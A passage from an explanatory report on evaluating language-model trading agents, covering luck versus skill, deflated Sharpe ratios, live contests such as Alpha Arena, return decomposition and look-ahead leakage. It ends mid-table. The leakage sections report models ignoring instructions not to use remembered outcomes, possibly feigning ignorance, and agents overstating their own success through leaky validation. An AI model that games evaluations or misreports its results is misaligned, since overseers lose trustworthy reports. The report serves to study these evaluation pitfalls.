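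Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, reaches a similar conclusion about strategies that language models discover. Confirming a moderate advantage in a strategy that trades infrequently would require decades of new data or a very broad set of investments.

The same formula can compare two models if one is treated as the other's benchmark. Suppose both accounts have a yearly volatility of 10% and their returns correlate at 0.95. The difference between their returns then has a volatility of about 3.2%. If one model's true advantage is 3.2 percentage points per year, the information ratio is 1, and an evaluator would need almost eight years to detect the advantage reliably. To detect an advantage as reliably in a 50-day test, it would have to be about 4 points over the 50 days, or roughly 20 points a year. Only six of the 210 pairs of models in LiveTradeBench's stock test finished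 at least that far apart.

Trading in several unrelated markets can shorten the test. If a strategy with an information ratio of 0.5 worked equally well in 16 such markets, its combined ratio would be 0.5 × √16, or 2, and the time needed would fall from 31 years to two. Sixteen American technology stocks wouldn't provide this benefit because their prices tend to move together. Forecasting tests with many separate questions come closer to providing it.

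*How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) shows that testing on more assets can make a ranking much more stable. It ranked 11 strategies in an artificial market with high volatility, under two sets of assumptions about how orders are carried out. The agreement between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order, was 0.24 with two assets and 0.85 with ten. The paper's main ranking used just two assets and 12 decisions, and the paper says its most extreme result applies only to tests that small.

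Running several copies of each model over the same weeks averages out random differences in their answers, but not the luck that all the copies share. If a model consistently buys Nvidia stock, every copy will do well in weeks when the stock happens to rise.

### The best result out of many

The winner of a contest has usually had both skill and luck, because people pick the winner after seeing the results. Suppose an investor tests ten worthless strategies for a year each. Each has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but the measured ratios have a standard deviation of 1, so the best of the ten will typically be around 1.6. The best of 100 will be around 2.5.

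Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, developed a correction for this kind of selection. It begins with the highest Sharpe ratio that luck would be expected to produce, which Gencay writes as

threshold = √V × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

N is the number of strategies tried, V is the variance of their Sharpe ratios, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.975) is 1.96. The threshold rises as an investor tries more strategies. It also rises when the strategies' results differ more, because the luckiest result is then likely to be further above the average.

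The next step compares the winning ratio with the threshold:

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ( (S − threshold) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × S + (kurtosis − 1) / 4 × S²) )

S is the winner's daily Sharpe ratio, the threshold is also daily, and T is the number of days. Skewness and kurtosis describe the shape of the return distribution. Rare but very large losses make the result less certain, as do frequent extreme gains or losses.

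The deflated Sharpe ratio is a probability. It gives the confidence that the winner's true Sharpe ratio is above the threshold, and analysts often require at least 95%. If a strategy has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 2 after one year of normally distributed returns, and it was the only one tried, the confidence that its true ratio is above zero is 98%. With the standard deviation of 1 from the earlier example, the deflated ratio is 66% if the strategy was the best of ten and 30% if it was the best of 100.

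Picking the top model on a leaderboard also selects partly for luck. The average Sharpe ratio in LiveTradeBench's stock test was 1.43. If 21 equally good models had returns with a correlation of 0.95, the best would be expected to reach about 2.4 through luck. GPT-4.1's 2.64 is only slightly higher. The selection effect is larger than the number of models suggests when evaluators try several prompts or settings for each one, as Quant-Arena did with levels of reasoning effort.

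An AI agent can worsen selection bias by testing dozens of strategies before a person sees any result. Gencay therefore built a system that records every strategy an agent tries. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 each searched through up to 100 candidates. None of the strategies they discovered passed the full set of tests, while simple buy-and-hold strategies did. Gencay also planted a strategy that used future prices. It had a Sharpe ratio of 35 and easily passed the deflated Sharpe test, which corrects for luck but not for leaked information.

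Few trading studies make such a correction. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) reviewed 91 papers on trading with language models, 75 of which tested a strategy. Only 9% of these 75 adjusted a result for the number of attempts, and 51% deducted no trading costs. Another 23 papers gave a number of trials, but 13 of them counted repeated runs of the same setup, not the number of strategies tried.

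The median test in the review lasted 12 months, and a quarter lasted six months or less. Thirteen papers stated a Sharpe ratio for their method in the abstract or conclusion, with a median of 2.0. Over a 12-month test, that is two standard errors above zero. This would be just significant if only one strategy had been tried, but it isn't far above what the best of ten strategies would achieve by luck. Language models coded the papers, and the papers weren't sampled systematically, so these figures may not hold for the whole field.

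### Alpha Arena

The first season of Alpha Arena, the best-known live contest, shows how quickly a lead can disappear. The start-up Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade six cryptocurrencies from 18 October to 3 November 2025. The models made a decision every two to three minutes, using prices and other numerical data but no news. They traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow a cryptocurrency's price and allow high leverage.

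The table gives the final balances implied by the profits and losses in Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto*.

| Model | Final balance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,232 | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | −30.8% |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | −45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | −56.7% |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | −62.7% |

Published results for the four losing models differ. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* uses balances shared by Nof1's founder, which show Claude at $5,799, GPT-5 at $4,126, and Gemini ahead of Grok. It also reports that the contest's website showed worse figures. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reports that GPT-5 lost more than 62%, which matches the table.

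Seventeen days of round-the-clock trading is less than a twentieth of a year, so the standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio is about 4.6. On 27 October, a week before the end, Qwen and DeepSeek had both roughly doubled their money. If the contest had ended then, both would have looked like very skilled traders. By 3 November, Qwen had lost most of its profit and DeepSeek almost all of its own.

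*Zero alpha* (2025) compared the models with a program that traded the same cryptocurrencies at random, with similar leverage and a similar number of trades. In about 10% of simulations, the random trader did at least as well as the model that was leading in late October. If that figure refers to a single random trader, as the description suggests, at least one of six independent random traders would do so about 47% of the time. *Zero alpha* concludes from its charts that the final results also looked no better than random trading. Even doubling the money in nine days was therefore weak evidence of skill, though these comparisons don't prove that the models had none.

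Nof1 itself warned in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, published during the contest, that early successes might be luck and that one short season had limited statistical power. The models' ranking had also changed from one trial run to the next.

In a later round, eight models received $10,000 for each of four contests in American technology stocks, which lasted two weeks. According to a Bloomberg article carried by ThinkAdvisor, six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models lost about a third of the money overall. If each result were an independent coin toss, six or fewer would be profitable about once in 3,700 tries.

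The 32 results were far from independent because the same eight models traded similar stocks under similar conditions. If the correlation between any two results was 0.5, the 32 results carry about as much information as two independent ones. One bad fortnight for a shared strategy could have caused many of the losses.

The same article cites the blog Flat Circle, which followed 11 arenas where AI models trade or bet. Every arena had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. A profitable winner is weak evidence of skill, because if eight models each had an independent 30% chance of making a profit, at least one would do so 94% of the time.

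The median result is more informative because it doesn't depend on one lucky model. It suggests that models in these arenas usually lost money, although the arenas differ in their rules and may cover some of the same weeks. The article takes the count as a sign that most models struggled to beat the market, but a model can beat the market without making a profit, for example by losing 5% while the market falls 10%.

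### Losses from fees and leverage

Some of the losses are hard to attribute to luck, because traders pay fees whether prices rise or fall. In Alpha Arena's first season, Gemini made 238 trades, compared with Claude's 38, and paid $1,331 in fees. Those fees were 13% of its starting money and almost a quarter of its total loss.

The gap was wider in the later round. Grok 4.20, which had the best result, made 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 with the same prompt. If each trade cost 0.05% of the account, 158 trades would use up about 8% of it and 1,418 trades about 51%.

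Leverage makes fees larger relative to the account, because exchanges usually charge them on the whole position. With ten times leverage, a fee of 0.05% costs 0.5% of the trader's own money when the position opens and about the same again when it closes.

Leverage also makes losses harder to recover. If a price rises 10% one day and falls 10% the next, an investor without leverage loses 1%. A trader who uses five times leverage on both days gains 50% and then loses 50%, losing 25% overall. High leverage can therefore ruin an account even if the trader's predictions are no worse than chance.

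Nof1's post gives an example of how much risk the models took. On 20 October, Claude had an account worth $12,296 and positions worth about $91,000, or 7.4 times as much. If all three of its cryptocurrencies had fallen 1%, it would have lost 7.4% of the account. Claude was up 23% then but finished the contest down 31%. Whether prices rose or fell in the following days was partly luck, but Claude chose the size of its positions.

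These habits may also be easier to measure than returns. Nof1 reports that across its trial runs, Qwen regularly took the largest positions and Gemini traded most often, even though the profit ranking changed between runs. Nof1 gives no figures for how closely the runs agreed.

Nof1 was partly responsible for these risks. In early trials, fees had wiped out many small profits, so Nof1 rewrote the prompt to encourage fewer and larger positions. It introduced leverage at the same time. The losses show how the models handled leverage under Nof1's instructions, and the same models might have taken much smaller risks with a different prompt.

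## Market exposure, efficient prices and what a return can show

A rising market, like luck, can make a poor trader look good, because an account full of shares then gains almost whichever shares it holds. To measure skill, analysts subtract the return due to this market exposure, or beta. They also subtract the return due to style exposure, which comes from favoring a type of stock, such as fast-growing companies or recent winners. The remainder is the skill return, or alpha.

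### Splitting a return

Wang estimates the parts with a regression on the account's daily returns:

r(t) − cash(t) = α + b × market(t) + s × size(t) + g × growth(t) + m × momentum(t) + e(t)

The left side is the account's return on day t minus the return on short-term government debt. Market is the S&P 500's return minus that same debt return. Size is the return of small companies minus that of the S&P 500, growth is the return of the Nasdaq 100 minus that of the S&P 500, and momentum is the return of recent winners minus that of recent losers. A least-squares fit gives the values of α, b, s, g and m that minimize the sum of the squared errors e(t). If b is 0.5, the account tends to gain 0.5% when the market gains 1%.

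Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, interpret the exposures as a recipe for a mix of passive investments and cash that would have moved with the account. Alpha is the average return beyond that mix. In this invented year, the market earns 20% more than cash and neither model has any style exposure:

| | Return above cash | Market exposure | Part due to the market | Skill return |
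|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 22% | 1.2 | 24% | −2% |
| Model B | 13% | 0.5 | 10% | 3% |

Model A earns more only because it holds volatile stocks in a good year. If the market had earned 20% less than cash, model A would have trailed cash by 26% and model B by 7%, with no change in either model's skill.

In Wang's results for 2020, Gemini 3.5 Flash earned 13.7% on average and Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, earned 10.6%. But Gemini's yearly skill return was −9.2%, while Llama's was +7.7%. This doesn't show that Llama traded skillfully, because nearly all of its skill return came from one of its three runs. Llama made only five decisions all year in that run, and even that result could have come from luck.

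The regression also estimates a single market exposure for each account over the whole period. If an agent holds mostly shares before a crash and mostly cash during the recovery, this bad timing lowers its alpha. Wang's skill returns therefore reflect timing as well as the choice of stocks.

*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead splits each day's return according to what the account held that day. Ten models traded the 300 large Chinese companies of the CSI 300 index in a replay from January 2024 to April 2026. Qwen3.6-Plus's daily returns added up to 70.3% and Claude Opus 4.7's to 51.8%, but their skill returns were −0.7% and +0.2%. Qwen's lead came entirely from market and style exposure, and Claude was the only model with a positive skill return.

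The rankings by skill return and by total return have a correlation of 0.95 when both use the average of each model's runs. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the two orders differ sharply. The largest change is for GPT-5.5, which is second by total return on their leaderboard but sixth by skill return. Most of that drop occurs because the leaderboard uses each model's median run, while the split of returns into market, style and skill uses the average, by which GPT-5.5 was already fifth in total return. Skill returns varied by 78 percentage points between models, compared with 17 for the style part and 13 for the market part. The choice of stocks therefore explains most of the gap between the best and worst models, although exposure explains why most of them made money.

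### Ninety-one runs in three markets

Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1 (November 2026), is the most detailed attempt to find skill in models' returns. It replays three periods of the US stock market for six models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 5.5. Each run starts with $100,000. After every fifth trading day, the model receives market data, the state of its account and news about 56 large companies, and it can hold shares in up to ten of them. It can't borrow or sell short. Orders go through at the next day's opening price, with trading costs. Some of the 91 runs show real company names and others disguise them.

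The software shows a headline only after the minute of its publication. Wang demonstrates the effect of this restriction with a rule that buys after good earnings news and sells short after bad news. The rule appeared to earn 0.32% per trade when a replay matched headlines to closing prices by date, but it lost 0.07% when it had to wait for publication and trade at the next opening price. Many companies report after the market closes, so the first version was trading on news that had not yet been published.

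The table shows average returns in the runs with disguised names, next to those of three simple alternatives. The trend rule buys and sells according to moving averages of past prices.

| Period | Lowest and highest model average | S&P 500 fund | Equal amounts of all 56 stocks | Trend rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2026, rising | −0.6% to 8.1% | 12.1% | 11.4% | 19.0% |
| 2022, falling | −8.4% to 1.4% | −18.6% | −12.4% | −5.9% |
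| 2020, crash and recovery | 0.9% to 25.4% | 17.2% | 40.1% | 67.4% |

The results for 2020 flatter any strategy that bought and held these stocks, because Wang chose companies that are among the largest today.

The models trailed the market when it rose and lost less when it fell, mainly because they held so much cash. On an average day, they had 57% of their money in stocks in 2026, 44% in 2022 and 49% in 2020. They also handled the 2020 crash badly. On average, they had 69% in stocks at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

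None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant skill return (alpha). Individual runs couldn't have revealed modest skill, because the typical standard error was 7.2 percentage points a year and only a skill return of about 14% a year would have been significant. The average skill return over all runs was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so these agents are very unlikely to have had a positive skill return on average.

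Market exposure made up 78% of the return in the median run. This share uses the absolute values of the parts, so an account with 7 points from exposure and −2 from skill would also score 78% (7/9). Two runs of the same model differed by an average of 5.2 percentage points, more than half the 8.7-point gap between the best and worst models of 2026.

Wang also checked the 9,101 individual purchases and sales by replacing each stock with a random one from the same sector, keeping the day and direction of the trade, and repeating this 1,000 times. If the agents had no skill, a run's average decision should beat half of the random versions. The runs beat 54% on average. Seven of the 91 runs were in the top 5% and six in the bottom 5%, where chance would put four or five in each. Twenty trading days after a decision, the stocks the agents had bought were 1.01% ahead of the S&P 500 fund, and those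 they had sold were 0.94% ahead.

All five models that traded regularly were more likely to buy companies with favorable news, but the news didn't measurably improve returns. When Wang removed the headlines from runs of GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, total returns changed by −0.3 percentage points (−3.4 to 2.7). Giving each company another company's headlines didn't measurably reduce returns either.

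Instructions had a much clearer effect. The cash rule, which told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% in cash in uncertain or risky markets, cut the agent's share in stocks by 30.3 percentage points, and the share fell in all six pairs of runs. The maximum drawdown shrank by 9.4 points. The change in return was anywhere from −19.4 to 4.5 points, so the six pairs showed that the model's behavior had changed but not whether the change was profitable.

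These are small and mid-size models with one general prompt, no tools and no private data. A stronger model or a specialized system might do better.

### Why a capable agent may earn nothing extra

An agent can interpret an earnings report correctly and still trade too late to profit, because prices move quickly when news comes out. In 2026, within about an hour of headlines about earnings or company forecasts, Wang's 56 stocks moved 0.54% in the expected direction relative to the S&P 500 fund. Someone who traded at that point and held until the next day's close gained another 0.24% after costs, which isn't reliably different from zero.

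*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) explains why prices contain most information but never all of it. In its model, the payoff of a risky asset has one part that traders can pay to learn and another that nobody can know. Those who pay then buy when the news is good, which raises the price, so everyone else can learn from the price for free. If prices revealed everything, nobody would pay for information, so prices would reveal nothing and paying would be worthwhile again. The market can settle only if something else, such as random changes in supply, also moves prices and hides part of the information.

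As long as some traders pay and others don't, the share of the variation in the knowable part that the price reveals is

1 − (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

Here a is the traders' aversion to risk, c is the cost of the information, and n is the variance of the knowable part divided by the variance of the unknowable part. If a and n are both 1, the price reveals 89% when the information costs 0.05 and 98% when it costs 0.01. Language models make it cheaper to read company reports and news. In this model of prices, when reading becomes cheaper for everyone, prices become more informative and any one reader has less to gain.

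Traders switch between paying for information and not paying until both groups are equally well off after the cost. Informed traders still earn more before that cost, but their advantage shrinks as more traders become informed.

Even private information can be hard to profit from, because anyone offered a trade has reason to suspect that the other side knows more. Dow and Gorton review the work on "noise traders", people who trade for reasons other than information. Economists added noise traders to their models partly because a better-informed trader usually can't profit without them.

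Arithmetic sets another limit, which Fama and French call equilibrium accounting. All investors together own the market, so if passive investors earn the market's return, active investors as a group must earn it too, before costs. Suppose the market gains 10% and the only three active traders manage equal amounts. If two gain 12%, the third gains only 6%. Costs of 1% each reduce their average return to 9%. If all three improve equally, the average is still 9%.

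This doesn't make a contest between language models zero-sum, because the models also trade with people outside the contest. All 21 models in LiveTradeBench could have beaten the market at the same time, at other investors' expense. That would have been impossible if most of the market's money had followed those models.

To make a profit, an agent may need an advantage that has little to do with judgement, such as private data, a faster news feed or cheaper execution. In *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026), four models developed signals for choosing Chinese stocks. In a simulation of 2024 and 2025, portfolios based on these signals beat the index by 6.6% to 10.1% a year. The models' research had found something in the data, but the portfolios turned over 11% to 19% of their value each day, and a trading cost of 0.1% reduced the margin to between −0.5% and 1.7%.

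### Luck and skill among fund managers

Fama and French looked for skill in the returns of 3,156 actively managed US stock funds from 1984 to 2006. Before expenses, the funds' combined portfolio earned almost exactly as much as a matching passive portfolio, but after expenses it earned about 1% a year less.

An average near zero can result from good and bad managers cancelling each other out. Fama and French therefore subtracted each fund's estimated alpha from its returns to simulate managers with no more skill than they needed to cover costs. They drew 10,000 random samples of months from these adjusted returns and recalculated every fund's result for each sample. Each sample used the same months for all funds to preserve their tendency to rise and fall together.

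If luck were the only difference between managers, the real results should have looked like the simulated ones. After expenses, the real results were worse at nearly every percentile. A fund at the 90th percentile had an alpha 1.01 standard errors above zero, compared with 1.30 in the simulations. Real funds matched the simulated ones only around the top 2% or 3%. Before expenses, there were more very good and very bad funds than luck would produce. Fama and French estimate that true skill returns before expenses had a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year, so only about one manager in six was more than 1.25% a year better than average.

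Differences that small would be very hard to detect in a trading test. If models' true skill returns varied as much as these managers' and each run had Wang's typical error of 7.2 percentage points, reliability would be 1.25² / (1.25² + 7.2²), or about 0.03. A static ranking whose true correlation with skill was 0.5 would then have an expected correlation of only 0.09 with measured skill returns. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that models might differ more than fund managers do, but mostly because some models do much worse than the market.

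Later work is less pessimistic about managers. *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Harvey and Liu, 2022) shows that Fama and French's method can miss funds with large returns from skill. It also shows that an earlier method, which had found more skill, tends to find skill even where none exists.

*Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* measures skill in dollars instead of percentages. A manager who beats the market by 2% with $50 million gains $1 million from other traders, while one who beats it by 0.2% with $5 billion gains $10 million. By this measure, the average fund gained about $3.2 million a year, and large differences between funds lasted for up to ten years. A percentage return can therefore understate the skill of someone who manages a lot of money. Account size cannot explain a low percentage return for a model with $1,000, because its trades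 are too small to move prices.

Professionals still find the market hard to beat. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA U.S.* reports that 67% of active funds that invest in large American companies trailed the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, and 79% did so in 2025. Fees don't fully explain this, since 67% of accounts run for institutions trailed the index in 2025 before fees, according to the *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025*.

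Their rankings hardly repeat from year to year either. ETF Trends reports that only 0.46% of the US stock funds in the top quarter in 2021 stayed there every year through 2025. If each year's ranking were random, the figure would be about 0.39% (0.25 to the fourth power). Fama and French warn that yearly rankings contain so much noise that a test like this can miss lasting skill. But when the order changes this much, even the best ranking of managers could have predicted little of it.

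### What similar returns say about decisions

A return above the market, after costs, measures an edge over other traders. Better decisions raise that return only if they use something that prices don't already reflect.

Efficient prices also protect careless traders. Suppose a share is fairly priced at $50. A careful model values it at $50, and a careless one values it at $70 and buys it. Because the careless model paid a fair price, its expected return is the normal one for that share. Its error adds only the trading fee and the extra risk of holding too much of one company. The two models therefore have nearly the same expected return, even though their valuations would receive very different marks in an exam.

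Returns can therefore be similar across models whose judgement differs widely. In Wang's runs with disguised names, Llama 3.2 3B had an average skill return of 0.6% a year over the three periods. The much more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 1.6%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash had −6.6%. Llama made between one and 20 decisions per run and usually bought one stock and kept it. It is unlikely to have been a better analyst than Gemini, and the errors are too large for the returns to show that it was.

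We would therefore expect no correlation between static rankings and returns if static tests measured judgement well but markets rewarded little of it, or if the tests measured nothing useful for trading. We can't tell which explanation is right from returns in large, closely watched markets.

Efficient prices don't fully explain why half of the language models failed to beat the index, though. Zhu and colleagues also tested 18 conventional machine-learning programs, trained on price data from before 2024. Fourteen of them beat the index over the same period, compared with five of the ten language models. Zhu and colleagues don't break down the programs' returns, so style exposure may explain the gains. Still, the results show that strategies learned from past prices could beat the index in this period.

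### When trailing the index is a mistake

A good reply to the efficient-market argument is that if prices are so hard to beat, a capable decision-maker should recognize this and trade very little. A model that loses to a passive index by trading constantly has failed at a decision that required no special information.

In Zhu and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6 traded between 73 and 101 times the value of their accounts each year, while the other six models traded between 14 and 44 times. The four heaviest traders finished last, 29 to 61 percentage points behind the index. At an average cost of about 0.1% per trade, fees would have accounted for roughly 16 to 22 points of that shortfall over the whole period. The rest came from the stocks they chose and when they traded them.

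The models could have traded less. The rules allowed them to hold all 300 stocks, and the prompt showed the index's return and stated that doing nothing was acceptable if they had no identifiable edge. A model could correctly answer every exam question about the cost of frequent trading and still trade this much.

Other shortfalls are harder to judge. Wang's agents trailed the S&P 500 fund in 2026 largely because they held cash, and the same caution saved them money in 2022. The prompt didn't specify how much risk the account's owner wanted, so a low return in a rising market doesn't prove that the caution was wrong. It would be fairer to compare the agents with a passive portfolio that has the same market exposure.

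Market returns are therefore better for identifying expensive mistakes than for ranking good decisions. A static ranking might predict which models avoid heavy losses but not how those models rank against each other, and a single correlation across all the models would not show this difference.

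## Live markets against replays of past prices

Wang and Zhu and colleagues could study several kinds of market because they used replays, which run models on past data released step by step. An evaluator can repeat a replayed year with another model, prompt or seed, which a live test doesn't allow. But the outcomes of a replayed year are already known and can reach the model, a problem called look-ahead leakage.

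Leakage can come from a model's training data or from the test's inputs. The training data, which runs up to a date called the knowledge cutoff, may cover events after the date being replayed. The inputs may also include later information, such as news that had not yet come out. Careful data handling can fix the inputs but can't remove what the model has learned.

### What models remember about past prices

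In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) measured GPT-4o's memory by asking it about specific dates. The model's training data ended in October 2023. To test its memory of headlines, they showed it a day's front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal* and asked when they had appeared.

| Question | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 closing level, average error | 0.61% | 16.87% |
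| Direction of the index's daily move, implied by those levels | 80.6% correct | 45.7% correct |
| Year of the headlines | 98.5% correct | 28.8% correct |
| Exact date of the headlines | 47.0% correct | 7.9% correct |

Recall was more accurate for large companies. The average error in recalled month-end share prices from 2014 to the cutoff was 3.2% for the largest fifth of companies and 15.2% for the smallest fifth. Most trading tests use large companies, where memory is the biggest problem.

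A model that answers poorly about past prices may still have memorized them. Given only the date, GPT-4o correctly identified the direction of Apple's monthly price move 73% of the time. This rose to 84% when the prompt included the previous two months' prices, compared with 56% in ten answers about months after the cutoff. Trading prompts usually include recent prices, so they may elicit more memorized information than a question that gives only the date.

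Telling the model to ignore what it knew didn't work reliably. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether US economic growth exceeded 2.5% in given quarters, with standing instructions to use no information from after 2010. It still answered correctly for 98% of the later quarters it gave an answer for. When the question repeated the instruction, the model declined to answer for 38 of 51 quarters and answered correctly for 69% of the rest.

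That lower score doesn't show that the instruction worked, because the model may have been imitating a less informed forecaster. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove more generally that once a model has seen the outcome, its answers alone can't be used to tell what it would have predicted without that knowledge. It may get a forecast right by recalling the outcome or get one wrong by pretending not to know it.

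The proof makes no assumption about how memory affects answers, and memory may hurt as well as help. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite a study in which forecasts from headlines improved when the company names were removed, apparently because the model's general knowledge about the companies had interfered. A replay of remembered years therefore doesn't necessarily set an upper limit on skill. If it did, Wang's failure to find skill in 2020 and 2022 would be even stronger evidence.

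### Comparing results before and after the cutoff

Evaluators often check for leakage by comparing a model's accuracy before and after its training cutoff. The later sample is usually small. Suppose a model predicts 60% of 1,000 price moves correctly before the cutoff, and its true accuracy afterwards is 50%. With 50 later moves, a standard test would detect the drop only about 28% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would require about 240 later moves.

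Zhang and Stadie (2026) argue in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that a large sample doesn't solve the problem either. Four leading models appeared to show leakage even though they could not have memorized the answers, which all became known after the models' cutoffs. Models know more about the period around their cutoff, so a model trained up to June should forecast July better than the following March. Zhang and Stadie prove that replay scores alone can't separate this effect from leakage and skill.

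One test for leakage uses outside information, such as the exact cutoff date or a matched comparison known to be free of leakage. Five models scored higher before their cutoffs than after, but this method found no significant leakage at the dates tested. A simple before-and-after comparison can therefore raise false alarms and miss real leaks.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) asks the model, separately from the forecast, whether it recalls the direction of each outcome. It then uses a regression to test whether forecasts are more accurate where recall is more likely. If they are, memory is probably contributing. However, a model may also know more about the businesses of companies whose prices it remembers, which could legitimately improve its forecasts.

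### Hiding names and dates

Another approach is to disguise the data. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, places, dates and numbers from the opening statements of company earnings calls. GPT-4o still identified every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, 66% of those by large companies and 31% of those by small ones. It did much worse with single headlines. Even for the largest companies, it named the right one only 7.5% of the time, which is still above the 1.4% expected from random guessing.

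A model can recognize a company without remembering what happened to it. GPT-4o was given a month of disguised headlines about one company and asked to identify it. It succeeded 21% of the time with headlines from before its training cutoff and 29% of the time with later ones, which it couldn't have memorized. It identified the year 50% of the time for headlines from shortly before the cutoff, but only 16% of the time for those after it. Knowing the year matters more for leakage, although recognizing Nvidia would still help a model in a replay of the years when Nvidia's shares rose enormously.

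Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, measures how much names and dates matter by running each period twice, once with the real ones and once with them disguised. In the disguised ("blind") version, stocks become S01, S02 and so on, dates become day numbers, and every price series starts at 100. The software also masks company names and well-known products in the headlines. Across 43 pairs of runs, showing the real names and dates raised returns by an average of 1.3 percentage points. It also raised market exposure by 0.21, so the models mainly held more stock.

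The models had memorized price moves from some of these periods. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, compared with 0.25 for moves after its training cutoff. For Llama 3.2 3B, the correlation for 2022 was only 0.06.

Luna showed little sign of using this memory. Real names didn't improve its forecasts, and in the falling market of 2022 it lost an average of 9.7% with names and 3.7% without them. A model that acted on its memory of that year would have held less stock when it knew the date. Other prompts might still lead Luna to use the memory, and disguised data can still be recognizable. For example, a market that loses a third of its value in 23 trading days looks very much like early 2020.

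Disguising the data can also change the task. Zhu and colleagues used four levels of masking and found that masking affected how models traded as well as their scores. If a model does badly on disguised data, it may lack skill, or the disguise may have removed information that a skilled trader needs.

Bencsik and colleagues disguised their data more heavily. Each row describes an unnamed futures contract on an unnamed day, using 178 measurements sorted into ten bands. Agents write programs that predict returns from these rows, then stake virtual money on the predictions. The disguise makes recall much harder, but the agents have no companies or news to interpret, so the test measures statistical modelling more than judgement about events. Bencsik and colleagues also didn't test whether a model could recognize the period from the measurements.

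### Later information in the inputs

Even a model with no memory of a period can benefit from a badly built replay. Wang's headline rule, for example, made money only when it traded on news before publication. To catch such errors, Wang replaces all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones and replays the model's recorded answers. If any prompt up to that day changes, later information has leaked into it.

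Wang tested this check by planting 48 leaks. It missed 12 when it examined days at fixed points in each period, because the agents traded only every fifth day and none of the days chosen in 2026 fell on a trading decision. Once the check used decision days, it caught all 48.

Agents can also introduce leaks themselves. In the test by Bencsik and colleagues, agents set aside some of their training days to estimate how well their programs would do. The programs predicted returns over 20 trading days, so the outcomes for consecutive days shared 19 of those 20 days. An agent that trained its program on Monday's outcome and checked it on Tuesday's was therefore testing it mostly on returns already used in training.

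In 28 runs, the agents picked these days at random. In 26 of those runs, they overstated the correlation between predictions and outcomes by more than 0.2, although typical programs achieved only a little over 0.1. The 115 runs that kept the days in time order had a median error of only −0.009. An agent's report of its own success can therefore be badly wrong even when the evaluator's data are clean.

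### Why a correction for luck cannot detect leakage

Gencay planted a strategy that used the next day's returns. Its yearly Sharpe ratio rose from 34.7 in 2017–2021 to 51.5 in 2022–2025, a period set aside for a final check. A strategy without leaked data, which bought recent winners and shorted recent losers, had ratios of −0.07 and 0.01 in the same periods. The strategy with leaked data passed the correction for luck, with a deflated Sharpe ratio of 1.00, the highest possible.

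The correction can't detect leakage because none of its inputs shows when the information behind a trade became available. It uses only the size and pattern of the returns, the number of days, and the number and spread of the strategies tried. It correctly ruled out luck as the explanation for the leaked strategy's returns.

A stricter correction for the number of strategies tried wouldn't help. If worthless strategies have Sharpe ratios with a standard deviation of 1, an investor would have to try more than 10^250 of them before expecting one to reach 34.7 by luck. Fresh data didn't help either, because the second period had the same leak.

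A ratio of 35 is suspicious, and Gencay advises questioning the data whenever a ratio reaches two digits. A small leak that raised a ratio from 0 to 1.5 would be much harder to notice. Gencay's system therefore lets agents combine only approved signals, none of which uses later prices. But a language model could still have learned in training which kinds of strategy did well in those years.

### What each kind of test gives up

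A live test rules out both kinds of leakage. *Going Live with DeepFund for Real-Time Fund Investment Benchmarking* (2025) tests live for this reason, and calls the flaw in replays a "time travel" problem. Its results show the drawback of testing over only one period. During a test that included a market crash over tariffs, only Grok 3 made money (1.1%), though half the models beat the S&P 500.

One model in that test invested about 90% of its cash immediately and lost up to 14.5%. Another kept about 60% in cash and bought as prices fell. Its caution seems to have suited a falling market, but it might have finished behind if prices had risen steadily, and nobody can rerun those weeks to check.

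Bencsik and colleagues show that results from a single period can be misleading. Their agents could test programs on a practice year before four later rounds of about a year each. Across 361 programs, scores in the practice year had a rank correlation of −0.62 with average scores in the later rounds, so picking the best program from the practice year would have been worse than picking at random. Some agents reversed their predictions to suit that year, and 24 of the 25 stakes they placed on reversed predictions lost.

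| Test | Remembered outcomes | Periods available | Can later models take the same test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | None | One, as it happens | No |
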